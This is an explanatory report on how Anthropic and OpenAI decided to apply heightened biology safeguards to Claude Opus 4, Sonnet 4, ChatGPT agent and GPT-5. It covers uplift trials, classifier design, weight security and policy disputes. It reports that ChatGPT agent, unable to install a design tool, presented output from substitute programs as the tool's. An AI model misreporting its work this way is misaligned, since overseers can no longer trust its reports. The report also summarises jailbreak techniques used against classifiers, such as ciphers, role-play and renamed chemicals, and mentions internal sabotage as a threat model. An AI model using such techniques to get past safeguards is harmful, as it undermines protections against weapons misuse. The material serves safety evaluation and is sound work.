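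### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

The early decision covered only Anthropic's most advanced model, so the tests had more influence on the decision about Sonnet 4. If they had shown that Sonnet 4 reached the thresholds of concern, Anthropic would have had to apply the safeguards to a second model. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but remained below them.

Two results support this. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× was only slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53× under the same rubric, and well below 2.8×. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

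Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long-form virology tasks, both in the middle range that was supposed to lead to further evaluation. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true but not enough to clear a model under its policy. Sonnet 4 also beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and tied with Opus 4 on the knowledge questions.

The uplift trial has a weakness here too, because participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

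Stein-Perlman criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had cleared Sonnet 4 or which tests had mattered most. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but both models could still be above the threshold. A better argument is that Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and Sonnet 4 was only a little stronger on the tests that involved people. However, this argument depends on the February decision being sound, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 69.7% on an earlier version of the virology tasks, so that test had not ruled it out either.

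Anthropic's case for releasing Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protection was probably good enough, mainly because of the uplift trial. But Anthropic explained this decision less than the one on Opus 4, even though only a mistake about Sonnet 4 would have left a dangerous model without that protection.

### Acting without knowing

Kaplan told Perrigo that when Anthropic cannot rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution". The reasoning behind this can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the model really is dangerous, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when

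*p* × *H* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. If the harm is large and the safeguards are cheap, even a small probability is enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack costing $10 trillion, and that safeguards would halve that chance. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards would avert $500 million of expected harm a year. If they cost $50 million a year, they are worthwhile as long as the model has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a company could be right to use them even if it thought its model was probably safe.

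The answer depends heavily on *H*. If the added chance of an attack were 1 in 100,000, the safeguards would avert only $50 million of harm, and they would only just cover their cost even if the model were certain to be dangerous. Nobody knows the real figure. Kaplan stressed how bad the worst case could be, noting that COVID had killed millions. Anthropic later described the scenario as low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully.

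The uplift trial also does not supply a value for *p*. The chance of about one in three that Opus 4 exceeded 2.8× concerns written plans. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that for its best estimates it relied on a probabilistic model, which it did not publish.

Because Anthropic had started early, it had already done much of the work of building the safeguards by May, so the remaining cost of using them was fairly low. If they had not been ready, the company might have had to delay its best model. If a delay would have cost $1 billion in the example above, even certainty that the model was dangerous would not have justified it, because the expected harm averted was only $500 million. Anthropic would also have borne the whole cost of a delay, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people, so it would have had a financial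 reason to underestimate *H*.

Anthropic's policy is designed to avoid this calculation by requiring safeguards for any model the company cannot clear, whatever they cost. The inequality explains why this rule makes sense, particularly since the company can remove unnecessary safeguards later but cannot undo an attack. In May 2025 both the rule and the calculation supported adding safeguards, so the episode did not test which Anthropic would follow if they conflicted.

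### Epoch AI's assessment

In June 2025, Ho and Berg concluded that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic had been largely justified in activating ASL-3.

Ho and Berg's main complaint was that high scores on biology benchmarks are ambiguous, because the benchmarks leave out most of the difficulties of real work. Models had also overtaken experts on most public benchmarks within about two years. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three benchmarks in common use, because it was designed to cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

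The less public tests were hard to assess at all. Without the rubric for the uplift trial, outsiders had to take Anthropic's results on trust. Ho and Berg accepted that Anthropic withheld some details to avoid helping attackers, but thought this could not explain why it left out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores. Developers also have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. This concern applies less to Opus 4 than to Sonnet 4, because Anthropic reached the less convenient conclusion about Opus 4.

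Sceptics of the whole threat argue that the tests miss the real obstacles to making a weapon, which are physical skills that people learn only by practice and well-equipped laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Anthropic's trial ended with a written plan, so it measured neither. Ho and Berg took the objection seriously but thought it might be overstated, since expert virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

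Anthropic's own evidence on physical skill came from a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. This suggests that inexperience may be less of a barrier than sceptics believe, although the procedures were simple and the study was far too small to settle the matter. Larger laboratory trials came later.

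Ho and Berg's defence of Anthropic depends on the company having claimed only that it could no longer show that Opus 4 was safe. Weak tests are enough to support that claim, though they could not show that the model was dangerous. The same argument applies to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg described o4-mini as broadly as capable as Opus 4, and o3 had the highest score on the virology test they trusted most. If poor tests and strong scores were a good reason to protect Opus 4, they were also a reason to protect these models, which OpenAI had released a month earlier without designating either.

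## May 2025: the safeguards Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to meet both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal assessment, argues that the company had met the deployment standard.

Under that standard, Anthropic must make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capability. The company must map the ways an attacker could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, fix failures quickly and monitor how well the defences work. It must also set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted model, and apply the standard to copies of the model that run on partners' systems. The most demanding criterion is that red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely"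 to be able to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.

The policy sets no numerical pass mark, so Anthropic had to decide what "robust" meant. It chose to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles on them. It acknowledged stricter readings, which would require protection against every path or perfect protection against the most likely ones, but thought the benefit would not justify the burden. Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable, since no safeguard is perfect, but Anthropic also wrote the standard and judged that it had met it.

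### Why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks

Anthropic based its threat model on advice from Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It expects that a novice would take weeks or months to make a biological weapon and that many steps would go wrong. The novice would therefore need answers to dozens of questions, and one leaked fact would contribute little. Anthropic says it did not design the safeguards to hide commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, though they may do so incidentally.

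An attacker who needs dozens of answers needs a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards for most questions in a forbidden domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper behind the new safeguards, argues that novices depend on such jailbreaks because they cannot check the answers themselves. They need a method that works reliably, covers most of the process and produces specific instructions. When Anthropic wrote the standard, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them.

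Partial access helps an attacker much less than full access when a process has many steps. In tests of a prototype, the most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at each of *N* steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting them all is 0.6 to the power of *N*, which is about 8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and 0.004% for twenty. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model that also allows for partial answers, and suggest that the safeguards could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude for long processes.

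They present this only as an illustration, and it holds only if the steps are independent. Often the steps would not be, because a trick that works on one question may work on the next. Attackers can also try again after a refusal. The calculation is a good argument for stopping universal jailbreaks, but it does not estimate the remaining risk well.

Anthropic was less sure that attackers would need the model for weeks. It conceded that a novice might get most of the benefit quickly, by using the model to write a good plan and then carrying it out alone. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, though it thought the safeguards would help against them too. This omission is awkward because the acquisition-planning trial that contributed to the designation measured exactly this kind of use, over two days at most. Anthropic would reply that a plan is far from a weapon and that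 a novice would need more help once the laboratory work began. That is plausible, but none of its published tests had established it.

### From written rules to classifiers

The main new deployment safeguard was a pair of classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block forbidden ones. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The process has four steps:

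1. Staff write the constitution. For Opus 4 it had three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to making a weapon. In a research version about chemical weapons, the rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model without training to refuse writes prompts that fall under each rule, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
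3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them into the form of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes language models on all of this, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text so that they learn what to leave alone.

Because the training data comes from the rules, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

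The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still generating it, because chatbot users expect text to appear immediately. After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set limit. By then the user has already seen the beginning, so the classifier has to detect harmful answers early.

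Sharma and colleagues built this requirement into the training. For an answer of *T* tokens, let *y* be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. Training minimises

*L* = λ × *L*(next token) + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the right answer. The sum includes every position, so a classifier that detects the harm only at the end is penalised for all the earlier tokens. The other term, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it helps to prevent overfitting.

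At the start of training, *p*ₜ is the estimate at position *t*. The researchers gradually replace it with the highest estimate so far, because in real use a single high estimate is enough to end the answer. Using the highest estimate from the start could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one position in each answer.

Each of the two classifiers can catch attacks that the other misses. For example, a user might ask the model to reply in a code that the output classifier cannot read, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block such requests. On a sample of the red-teamers' attacks, a model with only refusal training gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

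When Opus 4 was released, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's announcement said they blocked harmful "CBRN information". The restriction to biology appears in a footnote to Anthropic's longer report, which adds that the company was considering some other CBRN threats. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model still relied mainly on the older ASL-2 protections, such as training to refuse. This fits Anthropic's decision to guard the most likely paths, but the threat models that would justify the narrower scope are confidential.

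### How well the classifiers worked in early 2025

The research results come from two different systems, which are easy to confuse.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | 183 active red-teamers, more than 3,000 hours | Automatically generated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | More than 95% of attacks blocked, compared with 14% without classifiers |
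| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computing cost | High | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When they required full detail, the best report answered five. Many of the higher scores came from exploiting the automatic grader, for instance by getting the model to write very long answers that happened to mention the right terms.

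The researchers acknowledged that a system that refuses 44% of its users' requests is useless as a product. The later version was practical. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, although the effect was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. But this version had faced only automated attacks. The paper therefore showed that classifiers could withstand skilled human attackers and that they could be practical to use, but it did not show that one system could do both.

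The results of a public challenge in February 2025 were less reassuring. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic estimates that the four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

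The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the challenge showed that a few dozen hours of skilled work could defeat the classifiers. An attacker with basic training in biology might not have those skills, but could use a jailbreak that someone else had published.

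The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller models than the ones in the challenge, and Anthropic had set them to raise fewer false alarms, so it warned that they might be less robust. In automated tests, they blocked 98.3% of attacks that had drawn substantial detail out of a protected model during earlier red-teaming. An earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1%. The new classifiers therefore let through about three-quarters fewer of these attacks, but the attacks had been written to beat other classifiers, and someone who studied the new ones might have more success.

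The classifiers blocked every item from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, but only 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic did not consider the lower rates a failure, because both tests exclude the most hazardous material.

Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak often makes the model less useful. To test this, it asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Participants with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better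 than both other groups.

With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. The gap between the jailbroken and unprotected models is stronger evidence because it was large enough to show up even in such small groups. But this evidence covers only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would be as harmless.

### Finding and patching jailbreaks

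Since some jailbreaks were bound to get through, the rest of the deployment safeguards aimed to find them and limit how long they worked. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers over conversations after they take place. These offline monitors can reveal jailbreaks the live classifiers missed and help the company measure how often this happens, but they cannot stop an answer. How much they can check depends on the company's privacy rules and how long it keeps conversations. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

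The company also pays people to report universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invitation-only scheme that tested the new classifiers until 18 May, before they protected Opus 4. A successor scheme began the day Opus 4 was released. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how much detail a jailbreak extracted and how many questions it worked on. Anthropic calculated that someone who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. It acknowledged that the scheme would lose its value if black-market buyers paid more, and said it would look for signs of this and might raise the rewards.

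When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and retrain its classifiers to block them. To test this, the company divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour and checking took one or two more, although deploying a new classifier could take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a set of difficult biology problems, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to respond to an attack that exposed a basic weakness.

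Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Over a 90-day project, that could still give an attacker 9 to 18 days of access, and the attacker could easily ask dozens of questions in one day. The safeguard is much stronger if each answer leads to laboratory work that raises the next question, because the attacker then cannot save all the questions for a day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic believed that most dangerous projects would work this way. It also expected available jailbreaks to give somewhat worse answers, and said it would consider more costly measures if jailbreaks appeared far more often than predicted.

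Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic lets organisations apply for exemptions and manually checks that they are genuine, keep their systems secure and have followed its rules. Approved customers are exempt only from certain blocks. Anthropic continues to monitor their use and can restore the blocks. An attacker could still steal an approved customer's access key, so Anthropic has its contractors look for leaked keys.

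### Protecting the weights

None of these measures would work on a stolen copy of the model. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal gangs, terrorist groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and some Anthropic employees. The standard covers state-sponsored hackers only if they use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten other groups in the world with comparable means. Anthropic reasons that a model at this level should not add much to what such attackers can already do, and its ASL-4 tests are meant to confirm this.

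Anthropic said its security programme had more than 100 controls and that many were standard practice at other security-conscious companies. They included allowing only approved software on staff computers and requiring extra review of changes to sensitive code. Under two-party control, an employee who wants access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore should not be able to reach the weights with that account alone.

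The less common measure was a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit is useful because the weights are large, and the time needed to copy them out is their size divided by the permitted rate. If the weights took up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits (an invented figure, as Anthropic does not publish the real one), copying them would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it would take more than nine days, which would give the security team time to notice and cut the connection. A text answer is a few kilobytes, so a limit slows theft far more than it slows ordinary use.

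In May 2025, Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and said it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. To build the controls, Anthropic had already had to trace how data leaves its systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to detect.

There is less evidence that the security measures worked than there is for the classifiers. The standard calls for plans to audit the programme, including independent checks of whether the controls work. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also held several general security certifications that require audits, and it employed outside specialists to attack its systems. It did not report a completed independent audit of the finished ASL-3 controls. The standard also includes an expectation that about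 5 to 10% of staff work on security, and Anthropic reached 5.2% by counting people in "security-adjacent" roles.

### The amendment of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to meet, which it called a "minor revision" on its website. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. Version 2.2 of the policy excludes every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated insider", which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access.

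Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It considered the number of employees capable of stealing the weights too small to affect the risk much. The same security standard also applies to AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that threshold is the model sabotaging the company from within, which does not generally depend on theft.

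The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, welcomed the new protections but objected that the change might not be minor, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees could access one. If everyone who works with models outside a tightly restricted interface counts as having access, that could be a large share of the technical staff.

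Greenblatt also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot defend against its own staff may not be able to defend against these groups either. Two-party control partly addresses this, since one account should not be enough to reach the weights. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders, so excluding them from the standard did not leave the weights undefended against them. But a company can weaken defences that its policy does not require without breaking that policy.

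Greenblatt thought Anthropic had overlooked a biological weapons risk from thieves with other motives. As models become more valuable, someone might steal one for money and let it spread until a terrorist could use it. Anthropic calls this unlikely in its safeguards report because the thief would have to make the model widely available before the company could shut it down. But Anthropic also wrote in its activation report that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access at the centre of its threat model. Anthropic may be right that theft is less likely than a jailbreak, but theft would be worse because the company could not patch a stolen copy.

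Greenblatt's strongest objection was that a stolen model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher could speed up AI development at a less careful organisation, and that ASL-3 security has to be enough for every model up to the next threshold. Anthropic's answer about internal sabotage does not address this. The objection had less bearing on Opus 4, because its research abilities were not the reason Anthropic placed it under ASL-3.

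Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before changing it. The policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as the company decides it cannot rule out that a model needs it, even if the release is weeks away. If Anthropic decided this before 14 May, the stricter earlier standard applied. Greenblatt inferred that the company's defences probably met only the new standard, since otherwise it had little reason to make the change at the last minute.

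The timing is suspicious but does not prove a breach. Greenblatt suggested innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep. Anthropic might also have made its formal decision after 14 May, though he hoped not, because that would have left only eight days before the release. The company's early choice to use ASL-3 makes a late decision more plausible, since it had less reason to hurry the formal finding. Its published reasons do not explain the date, because none was specific to that week. Anthropic did not say what prompted the change, when it made the formal decision, or which defences were in place at the time.

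People later disagreed about the meaning of "insider". An Anthropic employee read it as including people at the cloud companies that run Claude. A critic replied that this would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when outside readers had assumed 50 to 100. The employee maintained that the policy was aimed mainly at individuals and small terrorist groups, but agreed to push for clearer wording.

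Greenblatt did not think the lower standard mattered much for Opus 4, and he considered most other companies' commitments worse. He was concerned that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had complied, which would matter much more with a more dangerous model.

### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

A separate dispute began on the day of the release. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the online newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant.

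After the article appeared, Anthropic told Obsolete that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. One employee called the accusation false, naming CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the thresholds and noting that the company had tested Opus 4 against both. The employee was right about CBRN-4, which covers help to state weapons programmes, but AI R&D-4 requires only ASL-3 security under the policy. The research threshold that requires at least ASL-4 security is AI R&D-5.

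Obsolete replied that the original promise had been more specific, covering both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to them. The policy contained no such tests for ASL-4, though Anthropic had run several on Opus 4. The policy did not define the ASL-4 safeguards either. Anthropic wrote only that it planned to add more information in a future update.

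Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise, so strictly speaking it did not break it. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, the company wrote that it had decided not to keep the commitment because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested another defence, that a precautionary designation might not count as reaching ASL-3. That defence is weak, since under the policy Anthropic must act as though such a model had crossed the threshold.

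Anthropic published a sensible reason for withdrawing the promise. But it withdrew the promise seven weeks before it was due, around the time the company was preparing to put its next model under ASL-3. The summary on its website mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the company could not simply change the policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process restrains the chief executive, but it gives outsiders no way to hold Anthropic to a promise its board has agreed to drop.

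### What Anthropic had built before the designation

By the time Anthropic designated Opus 4, it had been working on most of the safeguards for months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic publicly discusses two-party control of model weights |
| August 2024 | It offers rewards for universal jailbreaks of safeguards still in development |
| October 2024 | It publishes plans for its ASL-3 safeguards |
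| February 2025 | It publishes the classifier results and runs the public challenge |
| After the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It decides to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model |
| Until 18 May 2025 | Red-teamers test the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 22 May 2025 | It activates ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 |

Anthropic said in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) that it was developing the "next generation" of its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal scheme for paying independent researchers to find safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic's plans that October already included classifiers that would score an answer as the model wrote it, slower monitoring afterwards, rapid patching and exemptions for vetted users. For security,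 Anthropic planned controls on access to the weights, lists of approved software and decoy files to expose intruders, and said many of its planned measures were already in place. The security plans did not include limits on outbound data, which may be one reason those limits were still preliminary in May 2025.

Anthropic deployed the classifiers on Opus 4 about nine months after the first reward scheme. But under its policy, the company should ideally finish testing a model and decide on its safeguards within about a month of finding it notably more capable. If Anthropic had waited for the Opus 4 results before starting work on the classifiers, it might have had to delay the model for most of a year or release it with a cruder safeguard, such as blocking its answers on whole areas of biology.

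## July and August 2025: OpenAI's High designations in biology

OpenAI made its first High designation on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses websites, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. It made a second on 7 August for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. Both designations were precautionary and covered biological and chemical weapons. On 5 August, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models for anyone to download, after concluding that they were below High.

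### OpenAI's reasons for the first designation

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, had already said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High, and that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI had put early versions of its new safeguards on o3 and other models it considered below High, which had let it improve the software and "work out the kinks" in human review. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach the threshold.

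A month later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) argued that several recent gains, each of which looked minor, could together carry a model over the High threshold. Earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. That argument is a good reason for caution, because a company that compares each model only with the last one might never see a jump big enough to make it act. However, it does not explain why OpenAI acted at this step and not at the one before.

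Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was blunter than the system card. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the risk is very real" and that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He thought that without them, ChatGPT agent could give advice closer to an expert's, but he also said that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

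### ChatGPT agent's test results

OpenAI ran the same four biology tests it had used for o3, on a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | Compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of making a threat | About 20% (experts) | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with web access also above 20% at every stage |
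| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above the average | No higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA with written answers | 42% (median expert), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Highest score so far |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th-percentile PhD expert), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | Earlier models also between the two |

On these tests, ChatGPT agent did not pass any human baseline that o3 had not already passed. OpenAI also revised o3's ProtocolQA result. In April it had reported that a version of o3 with web access scored 43%, just above the median expert. It then removed more cases in which the model could have found answers online, and o3's score fell below the experts'.

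SecureBio found a clearer difference. Eight of its staff used ChatGPT agent without its safeguards and judged it roughly equal to o3 but better at tasks that involve finding and combining many sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to an attacker. They also gave it 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually failed, along with 10 controls. It performed much like o3, failing the hard questions and answering the controls.

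The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have about a 5% chance of getting four or more right. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but only on questions that SecureBio chose to suit the agent's strengths.

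SecureBio's longer tasks gave mixed results. The agent designed DNA fragments perfectly in nearly every run and partly completed a task on obtaining a pathogen, avoiding an error that had stopped earlier models. But it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Two of SecureBio's virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models and that it could handle background, experimental design and practical help in a single request.

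OpenAI separately asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unprotected model. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to an expert on knowledge questions but did worse when it had to act, partly because of technical faults. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields the most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. It still made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

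This does not fit the High threshold neatly, since High concerns novices. The experts worried about a resourceful novice who persisted, but said that an inexperienced user would still need practical skills. Their findings better match the other danger in OpenAI's threat model, direct help to experts who want to make or modify known threats. OpenAI's framework does not require safeguards against that danger at High, but the company said it had put them in place anyway. Specialists from the firm Signature Science found no significant help beyond existing resources for wholly new threats, which belong to the Critical level.

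### The novice study

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people without a background in biology. Through a contractor, it recruited people trained in other sciences, technology, engineering or mathematics and gave each two 60-minute quizzes. They took one with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with those resources and ChatGPT agent. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers about producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin.

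| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of *d* = 0.6, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. It then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got *p*-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. From these, it concluded that the model had no large effect.

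OpenAI's conclusion about large effects is fair. Failing to show that an effect is large does not normally prove that it is small, but these *p*-values are so high that they are evidence against a large effect. If OpenAI had tested whether the effect was *below* 0.6, it would have got *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01.

The study could not rule out a moderate effect. On the abrin quiz, people with the agent scored 5.8 points higher. The margin of error is √(4.3² + 7.9²), or about 9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. On the anthrax quiz, the range is from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 11.

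The participants used the product with its safeguards on, so the study measured whether novices could get help despite the safeguards, not what the model could do without them. Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial had measured Claude Opus 4's capability without safeguards, but OpenAI reported no equivalent for ChatGPT agent. It based the agent's High designation on knowledge tests and expert opinion.

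OpenAI also drew a conclusion from the study that hour-long quizzes can't support. Its list of remaining risks includes users who gather harmful information a little at a time, over many sessions. OpenAI called this risk low because the novices had gained no significant uplift, but they had only an hour per quiz and no chance to gather information this way.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and says it "remains on the cusp" of High. The card gives a new reason for the designation, which OpenAI made "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

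The test results fit that explanation, because they show almost no progress in biology since o3. ChatGPT agent still had the highest score on ProtocolQA, and o3 still led on tacit knowledge. GPT-5 led on TroubleshootingBench, a new test built from unpublished laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves, but only by one percentage point over o3. SecureBio compared versions of the two models that OpenAI had trained not to refuse:

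| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 40.6% | 40.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 42.9% | 46.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Biology | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| DNA fragment design | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Fragment design that also evades screening | 0.579 | 0.493 |
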